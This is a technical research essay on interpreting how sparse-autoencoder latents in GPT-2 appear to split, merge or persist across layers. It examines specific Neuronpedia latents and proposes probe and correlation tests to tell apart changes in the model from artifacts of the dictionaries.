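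A similar problem is known from comparisons between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines latents that a crosscoder assigns only to the chat-tuned version of a model. It describes two artifacts that can produce this assignment: Complete Shrinkage, where the sparsity penalty removes a latent's direction for the base model even though the concept is present there, and Latent Decoupling, where other latents represent the concept in the base model. In one crosscoder with 16,384 latents, 265 appeared to belong only to the chat model. Many of these showed one of the artifacts, but some were specific to the chat model. Between layers, decoupling would occur if the earlier layer's reconstruction used separate latents for "evidence" and legal text while the later layer's used the courtroom child latent.

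The latents a crosscoder learns also depend on the random seed. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the 50 most important latents recurred with another seed. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs before training raised that share to 83–93%. Normalizing the inputs helped much less. A crosscoder trained on unmodified activations could therefore give unreliable results for the latents that seem most important.

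RouteSAE, introduced in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), is less suited to the question. A small router adds up the activations from several layers, chooses one layer, and passes that layer's vector to a shared SAE. If the router chooses layer 5 for one use of "evidence" and layer 9 for another, different latents might fire because of the layer or because of the text. The router also multiplies the vector by its confidence in the choice, so activation strengths aren't directly comparable. A researcher could bypass the router and encode both layers with the shared SAE, but this would amount to the one-dictionary test. Shi and colleagues write that the method is not yet optimized for finding features that span layers.

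Kaneko and colleagues train a separate dictionary for each layer. The decoder at layer $t$ predicts the stream at layer $t+1$, and the encoder at layer $t+1$ turns that prediction into latents. The loss is the squared difference between these latents and the ones the encoder produces from the real stream. Training starts at the final layer and works backwards, keeping each later dictionary fixed.

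The links between layers come from multiplying the later encoder by the earlier decoder. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for speech had two main successors, one for what was said and one for who said it, which accounted for 22% and 18% of the total strength of its links. In another chain, latents for attribution merged into a shared successor. The objective rewards the earlier dictionary for separating content from attribution if the earlier stream allows it. The split is therefore some evidence that the distinction wasn't easily available in that stream, although the limit of 32 active latents could also have kept it out of the dictionary.

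These are selected examples, and the percentages come from weights instead of activations on text. They also don't account for the sign of a link, so a "successor" could be a latent that the earlier one suppresses. Kaneko and colleagues caution that their measures of correspondence partly overlap with the training objective, and their controls show how much this can matter. Using the current stream unchanged as the prediction for the next layer gave an average $R^2$ of 0.323 over eight models, compared with 0.587 for the full method, so the slow change of the stream alone was enough to give over half of the measured predictability. A free linear map between the two sets of latents produced much more concentrated links than the full method, but its $R^2$ was only 0.309, so links in the weights can be strong without improving predictions of what the later latents do.

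### Combining the results

No single test covers every form of refinement. Probes can miss amplification, and a later-layer latent may fail to fire on the earlier stream only because its encoder doesn't fit that stream. The tests also apply to merges. If the earlier layer's narrow latents still fire separately on the later stream, and a probe can still tell the variants apart, the model hasn't erased the difference. If both tests fail even after correcting for mean and scale, erasure is the better explanation.

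| Child's encoder on the earlier stream | Wider dictionaries at the earlier layer | Linear probe, before and after | Replacing the layer's updates | Reading for a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires about as often | Child appears with modest widening | High, high | Little effect | The dictionary caused the split |
| Silent until mean and scale are matched | Child appears with modest widening | High, high | Little effect after the same correction | The activations shifted, and the dictionary caused the split |
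| Mostly silent | Child absent | Low, high | Children stop separating without attention's output | Attention added context |
| Mostly silent | Child absent | Low, high, but a nonlinear probe succeeds before the MLP | Children stop separating without the MLP's output | The MLP reformatted the distinction |
| Weak or silent | Child appears only at great width | High, high, with a larger gap between the groups after | The gap shrinks | The layer amplified the distinction |
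| Silent | Child appears with modest widening | High, high, with the same gap | Child falls silent, but a new probe still succeeds | The layer moved the distinction to a new direction without refining it |
| Fires on about half the cases | Child appears with moderate widening | Medium, high | Partial loss | Several layers probably built the distinction, so the tests should cover all of them |
| Mostly silent | Child absent | Low, high | Little effect unless both outputs are replaced | The layer refined the concept, and attention and the MLP can each supply the distinction |
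| Any result | Any result | Low, low | Any result | The child doesn't represent the proposed distinction |

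## Case studies where the two are easily confused

Several of the latents that Balcells and colleagues describe in GPT-2 small look like concepts that divide, narrow or merge across layers. Nobody seems to have tested whether the model causes these changes, either by training probes for the concepts or by running one layer's dictionary on another layer's residual stream. The published similarities, the dictionaries and the model's design still narrow down the possible explanations, in some cases considerably.

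Balcells and colleagues write each latent as its layer and number, so 4/8314 is latent 8314 in the dictionary for layer 4. Each dictionary reads the residual stream entering its layer, so a change between layers 2 and 4 includes whatever layers 2 and 3 added. According to Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each of these latents, the layer 0 dictionary reads the stream entering the model's first block. That stream is the embedding, which depends only on the token and its position, so a latent there can't respond to context, even if its label mentions a context.

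The labels come from GPT-3.5 and are sometimes wrong, as with the "pad" latent. In another pair, the layer 5 latent is labeled as places, particularly beaches, and the layer 6 latent as "Palm Beach". The layer 6 latent fires on 85% of the tokens where the layer 5 latent fires, so the concept may not have narrowed as much as the labels suggest. Either the layer 5 latent responds mostly to Palm Beach or the layer 6 latent responds to much more than that.

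Neuronpedia also gives each latent's density (the share of tokens on which it fires) and the tokens its decoder direction most promotes and suppresses. These token lists are computed from the weights, so they don't repeat the labelling model's mistakes. They are less informative in early layers, because many later layers still act on the direction before the model makes its prediction. Balcells and colleagues give no ablation results for the individual links discussed here.

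### "Evidence" in general and evidence in court

Latent 2/24349, in layer 2, fires on "evidence" in texts about court cases, the causes of economic phenomena and scientific data, while latent 4/8314, in layer 4, specializes in court evidence. Balcells and colleagues found both in the same community of a graph that linked latents by necessity scores. Their post, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, describes the layer 2 latent as specializing into latents in later layers.

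They measured necessity only between adjacent layers, so the link between these two latents runs through layer 3. High necessities at both steps don't guarantee a high necessity overall. Suppose a layer 3 latent fires on 1,000 tokens and the layer 2 latent fires on 900 of them, giving a necessity of 0.9. If a layer 4 latent fires on only 90 of the 1,000, the necessity at the second step is 1. But all 90 could be among the 100 tokens that the layer 2 latent misses, which would make the overall necessity 0. Belonging to the same community doesn't establish the link either, since one published community contains latents for two different names, "allen" and "adams".

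If the model refined the concept, attention in layer 2 or 3 moved information from words like "trial" or "prosecutor" to the position of "evidence", where those words had previously had little effect. But attention in layers 0 and 1 ran before the first dictionary read the stream, and could have brought in the courtroom context then. In that case, the layer 2 dictionary may have had no latent for it.

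The two dictionaries weren't equally able to represent it. They have the same width, but if the figures released with them are right, only 80% of the latents at layer 2 ever fire, compared with 98% at layer 4. That makes about 19,700 working latents at layer 2 and 24,000 at layer 4, so the later dictionary is in effect 22% wider. The reported L0 also rises, from 19 to 33. Sparsity affects how well latents match between layers. For layers 20 and 21 of Gemma 2 2B, *Mechanistic Permutability* reports that matched latents predicted the next layer better when the dictionaries had an L0 of about 70 than when they were sparser or denser.

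It isn't clear whether the general latent survives at layer 4. The Neuronpedia page for 4/6551 has two labels. The one from GPT-3.5 is about evidence or proof in political contexts, and the one from GPT-4o-mini is just about evidence or proof. If the first label is right, 4/6551 is a sibling of the court latent. If the second is right, it is the general latent, still present two layers later alongside the court latent, and the concept hasn't split.

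Other contexts seem to have their own latents in later layers. Neuronpedia labels one at layer 5 as evidence of causation, and others at layer 9 as "evidence-based" decisions and anecdotal evidence. To count as children of one parent, such latents would have to appear in the same dictionary and together cover most of the parent's tokens, and we can't tell from the labels whether they do.

Dictionaries also differ in how they divide the concept in the middle of the model. One at layer 6, trained by Apollo Research with another method, has a single latent whose Neuronpedia label covers both legal proceedings and scientific evidence. At layer 8, a dictionary on Neuronpedia with only 3,072 latents has a broad latent for evidence or proof that fires on 0.54% of tokens. It promotes "tampering", which suits a courtroom, as well as "suggesting" and "demonstrating", which suit a scientific paper.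 Both latents can be explained by these dictionaries dividing the concept less finely. This is simpler than supposing that the model merges the concept after splitting it, as someone who compared either latent with 4/8314 would conclude.

None of this shows that the court context was readable at layer 2. A researcher could find out by training the probe for courtroom uses described earlier on the residual streams entering layers 2 and 4. If the probe did much better at layer 4, replacing the attention outputs of layers 2 and 3 one at a time would show which layer brought in the context.

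### "Special" and the special agent

The second apparent split starts at feature 5/16673, which detects "special" in several contexts. Balcells and colleagues describe feature 7/5871, two layers later, as focusing on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. Like the first, this community of features is based on necessity scores between features in adjacent layers.

A change in the model would mean that layer 5 or 6 added something about the police to the vector at "Special". That information could be only so specific, because GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens. Without access to the "Agent" that follows, it can't determine at "Special" that a title is coming, although an earlier mention of the FBI would make one likely.

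Latent 7/5871 may not be about titles. Its second label on Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o-mini, is about special operations and military entities. The latent promotes "Ops" and "Interest", along with endings such as "ized" and "ties", as in "Specialized" and "Specialties". These endings suggest that it fires on "Special" itself, in more than one kind of text.

It also has a better candidate for a predecessor. On Neuronpedia, latent 5/2382 has the labels "mentions of 'Special' entities or terms" and, from GPT-4o-mini, "Special" in contexts related to organizations or military groups. The tokens listed for the supposed parent, which Neuronpedia also gives, overlap much less with the child's:

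| Latent | Density | Promoted tokens shared with 7/5871 (of 10) | Suppressed tokens shared with 7/5871 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/16673, the supposed parent | 0.022% | 6 | 1 |
| 5/2382, the alternative | 0.021% | 8 | 6 |
| 7/5871, the supposed child | 0.022% | | |

The shared endings aren't very informative, since they would follow any form of the word. The suppressed tokens are more informative because they have no obvious connection with "special". Two latents that both suppress "Twain", "kj", "iHUD" and "76561" probably have similar decoder directions.

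The densities also fit poorly with a split. A child that covers only some of its parent's cases should fire less often than the parent, but these two fire equally often. This isn't conclusive, because Neuronpedia's density probably includes weak activations, which Balcells and colleagues leave out. The child could be narrower by their count and still match the parent's density by firing weakly elsewhere.

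The general latent seems to remain after the supposed split. Latents for the word "special" whose labels mention no particular context appear at layer 6 (6/6645 on Neuronpedia) and layer 8 (8/198). More specific latents already appear at layer 5, before the supposed split. According to Neuronpedia, 5/2027 covers law enforcement and special operations, and 5/20549 covers special counsels and their investigations. Part of the distinction may come from the tokenizer, which gives "Special" and "special" different tokens. At layer 0, where context plays no part, one of Neuronpedia's labels for 0/7421 describes repeated instances of "Special" with a capital S.

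Most likely, then, 7/5871 continues 5/2382, and nothing split between layers 5 and 7. In that case there is no split from which to infer a refined concept, since the earlier dictionary already had a latent for the child. Recording the activations of all three latents on the same text would settle this. If 5/2382 and 7/5871 correlated at 0.95 or more, they would count as one latent passed through the model under Balcells and colleagues' rule. If neither layer 5 latent correlated well with the child, the next step would be to run the child's encoder on the residual stream entering layer 5.

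A sharper latent may still develop later. At layer 11, Neuronpedia lists a latent for special agents that promotes "envoy", "counsel" and "prosecutor". But these words complete a title, and we would expect a latent so close to the output to promote likely next words.

### The "panic" chain

One chain of latents seems to show a concept changing at every layer, at least to someone who reads only the labels:

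| Latent | Label | Correlation with the next latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0/21891 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1/19235 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2/20272 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3/18762 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4/17895 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5/21017 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

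The concept appears to widen from panic to fear, narrow to a single word, widen again to distress and crisis, and return to panic. Balcells and colleagues present the chain as an example of one latent passing through the layers, and the correlations support this. If one latent fired on "fear" and "alarm" as well as "panic", and another fired only on "panic", they could correlate at 0.99 only if the other words made up no more than about 2% of the first latent's squared activation. "Fear" is a common word, so its share would be far larger.

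Little could have split off, according to the square-root rule for clean splits. The latent could have lost at most about 6% of its squared activation at the first step, 2% at each of the next three, and 4% at the step to layer 5. Even with all these losses, the layer 5 latent would keep 85% of the original latent's squared activation and correlate with it at 0.92.

Other kinds of drift could add up to more. The correlations in the chain guarantee only that the first latent and the layer 5 latent correlate at

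$$\cos\big(\arccos 0.97 + 3\arccos 0.99 + \arccos 0.98\big) \approx 0.64$$

or higher. A value that low would require every small change to push in the same direction, which is unlikely but easy to check: a researcher need only correlate 0/21891 with 5/21017 directly. Looking at the text on which each latent fires would deal with the labels.

Even a correlation near 1 wouldn't rule out that the model refines the concept. The model could infer from context whether a panic is financial or medical and represent this along other directions, while the latent for the word stayed unchanged. A probe for the two senses would detect this, but the chain wouldn't.

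### Two latents before "Estonia" and two before "lamb"

Latent 2/20513 responds to mentions of Estonia, and two latents at layer 1 each have a necessity of at least 0.999 for it. The label for 1/9238 describes places in the Baltic region, and the label for 1/12192 describes place names, especially Estonia, and people involved in legal matters. If the model computes the AND that this pattern suggests, layer 1 combines a region with a more specific clue to produce a country.

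The rival explanation is that 1/9238 is already the Estonia latent. Its second label on Neuronpedia reads "particularly Estonia", and Neuronpedia lists its density as 0.009%, compared with 0.010% for the later latent. If the later latent fires only where the earlier one does, and about equally often, they must fire on nearly the same tokens, and the second input adds nothing. This is suggestive rather than certain, because the densities and the necessities come from different collections of text and probably use different thresholds. The promoted tokens do shift a little, with "Baltic" well ahead of "Estonia" for the earlier latent and "Eston" and "Estonia" tied for first for the later one.

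The label of the second input looks doubtful. According to Neuronpedia, the tokens that 1/12192 promotes are mostly word endings such as "stasy", "pecially" and "senal", which would complete "ecstasy", "especially" and "arsenal", and none is a place name. The necessity implies that it does fire on mentions of Estonia, but at 0.052% it fires about five times as often as the Estonia latent, so it must mostly fire on something else, perhaps the beginnings of words.

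There is also reason to doubt that layer 1 could have made Estonia newly distinguishable. The usual spelling, with a space before it, is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a linear classifier should be able to tell its embedding from Latvia's before any layer has acted. Layer 1 could still amplify the difference, or help identify the country by combining the pieces when the tokenizer splits the name.

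Latents in later layers aren't steadily narrower either. Layer 4 again has a latent for Baltic countries (Neuronpedia's 4/6446), and layer 10 has one that covers Estonia and Finland together, with a density of 0.043% on Neuronpedia. A graph that happened to link these latents would show the concept narrowing and then broadening.

The "lamb" example has the same form. Latent 2/1218 responds to references to lamb. Its two inputs are 1/1411, whose label is about animals and specifically sheep, and 1/13700, for the word "Lamb" next to a specific suffix. The meaning could change more here, since "Lamb" can also be a surname. The sheep latent might fire on "sheep" and on the animal "lamb", and the "Lamb" latent on the animal and the surname. Their overlap would be the animal, which 2/1218 seems to represent.

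Whether the overlap matters depends on a number that Balcells and colleagues don't report for this pair, the sufficiency of 1/13700:

| How often 2/1218 fires when 1/13700 does | What else is true | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | 1/13700 fires almost only where the sheep latent does | The "lamb" latent passed through, and the sheep latent is just a broader category |
| Much less often | 2/1218 fires wherever both inputs do | The later latent behaves like an AND |
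| Much less often | 2/1218 also misses many tokens where both inputs fire | Something besides the two inputs distinguishes its cases |

Even a true AND would be weak evidence of refinement. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the two input features are present and 0 when they are absent, each along its own direction in the stream. A linear classifier can detect the combination without any help from the layer, by testing whether

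$$a + b > 1.5$$

An OR needs only a lower threshold, 0.5. In the "not bad" example, by contrast, no linear classifier could solve the problem before the MLP acted. So when two latents in one layer fully determine a later latent through an AND or an OR, a linear classifier could probably already read the distinction in the earlier layer. The later layer may have given the distinction its own direction or amplified it.

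The third row of the table is the interesting one because it is compatible with high necessity for both inputs. A researcher could look for such a case by collecting tokens on which both inputs fire, then using a probe to test whether the tokens that feature 2/1218 picks out were already separable at layer 1.

Balcells and colleagues give another example that is easier to judge. Two latents at layer 0, one for redesigning buildings and one for refurbishing them, are both necessary for a latent at layer 1 about renovation. The layer 0 latents depend only on the embedding, so both must be responding to the same words, such as "renovation" itself, and their overlap was fixed before the model did any computation.

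### "Life" and "currently"

Some of the OR-like links look like merges. For example, latent 1/17435 responds to "Life", and two latents at layer 0 have a sufficiency of at least 0.999 for it. They are 0/303, whose label is about organizations with "Life" in their names, and 0/7012, whose label is about MetLife Stadium and Half-Life.

Neither latent can detect an organization or a stadium from the embedding alone, but they could differ in which token they respond to. GPT-2 has one token for "Life" with a space before it and another without, and "MetLife" and "Half-Life" would both contain the one without. If that is the difference, the two latents represent two spellings of the same word.

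The model might then bring the spellings together in layer 0 by writing a common direction for both. Later layers could then treat them alike, much as Llama2-7B does with two ways of dividing "advanced". But the embeddings of the two tokens may already share most of their direction. In that case, the only difference is that layer 0 has a finer dictionary.

The dictionary at layer 0 is likely to be finer than the one at layer 1. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and the layer 0 dictionary has about 19,700 working latents, or one for every two or three tokens, so it can give many common tokens their own latents. At layer 1, the same token has a different vector in each context, and a dictionary of similar size has to cover that variety too. Variants of a word would therefore often lose their separate latents between layers 0 and 1, even if the model did nothing to merge them. The same applies to a pair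 of web browser latents at layer 0 that lead to one at layer 1.

To decide the "Life" case, a researcher could measure how much of the two tokens' vectors lies along a shared direction before and after layer 0. A large increase would mean the model had strengthened the common category. A separate probe for the space at layer 1 would test whether the model had erased that information.

The other merge is harder to interpret. At layer 1, latent 1/1208 is labeled as current status or ongoing actions, and 1/6032 as current states or occurrences. Both have a sufficiency of at least 0.999 for 2/4672, which is labeled as the word "currently". These labels can't all be right. If the later latent fires whenever the earlier ones do, it must be at least as broad as they are, but a single word is narrower than "ongoing actions". Most likely all three latents respond to "currently", and the earlier two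 divide its uses in a way the labels don't describe, such as by capitalization or context.

If the two earlier latents differ by capitalization, this is the "Life" case again, one layer later. If they differ by context, attention in layer 0 must have supplied the difference, and layer 1 might have removed it or kept it. To check, one would first read the passages on which each earlier latent fires, then run the layer 1 dictionary on the stream entering layer 2 to see whether the two latents still fire on their separate cases.

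A better candidate for a merge by the model is between layers 3 and 4. A latent for the word "sought" and another for legal or financial terms about seeking something both lead to latent 4/12885, which responds to seeking or looking for something. Different forms of a verb have different tokens, so a direction they share would be a real category. Again, nobody seems to have checked whether layer 3 already had that direction.

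### Verdicts

There seems to be no published example of a parent latent with its children from a model released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent equivalent is in Gemma 2 2B, where Laptev and colleagues trace latent 14548 at layer 24 back through a graph of scientific concepts. Their graph follows one latent to its nearest predecessors, so it doesn't show whether siblings cover the predecessors' other cases. For the GPT-2 latents, the evidence allows these verdicts:

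| Case | What Balcells and colleagues report | Verdict | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" to court evidence, layers 2 to 4 | Same community, based on necessity | Undecided. The later dictionary has more working latents, and the general latent may survive | Probe for courtroom uses at both layers |
| "Special" to a law officer's title, layers 5 to 7 | Same community, based on necessity | Probably no split, since layer 5 seems to have the child already | Correlate 5/2382 and 5/16673 with 7/5871 |
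| "Panic", layers 0 to 5 | Correlations of 0.96 or more | The latent hardly changes from layer to layer, although its labels do | Correlate the first and last latents directly |
| Baltic latents to "Estonia", layers 1 to 2 | Two necessities of at least 0.999 | Probably the same concept in both layers, perhaps amplified | Sufficiency of 1/9238, and the size of the difference before and after |
| Sheep and "Lamb" to "lamb", layers 1 to 2 | Two necessities of at least 0.999 | Undecided, but a simple AND would already be readable at layer 1 | Sufficiency of 1/13700, then a probe where both inputs fire |
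| Two "Life" latents to one, layers 0 to 1 | Two sufficiencies of at least 0.999 | Probably a finer dictionary at layer 0, though the model may also strengthen the common direction | Shared part of the two tokens' vectors before and after |
| Two present-time latents to "currently", layers 1 to 2 | Two sufficiencies of at least 0.999 | Undecided, with labels that contradict the measurements | Run the layer 1 dictionary on the stream entering layer 2 |
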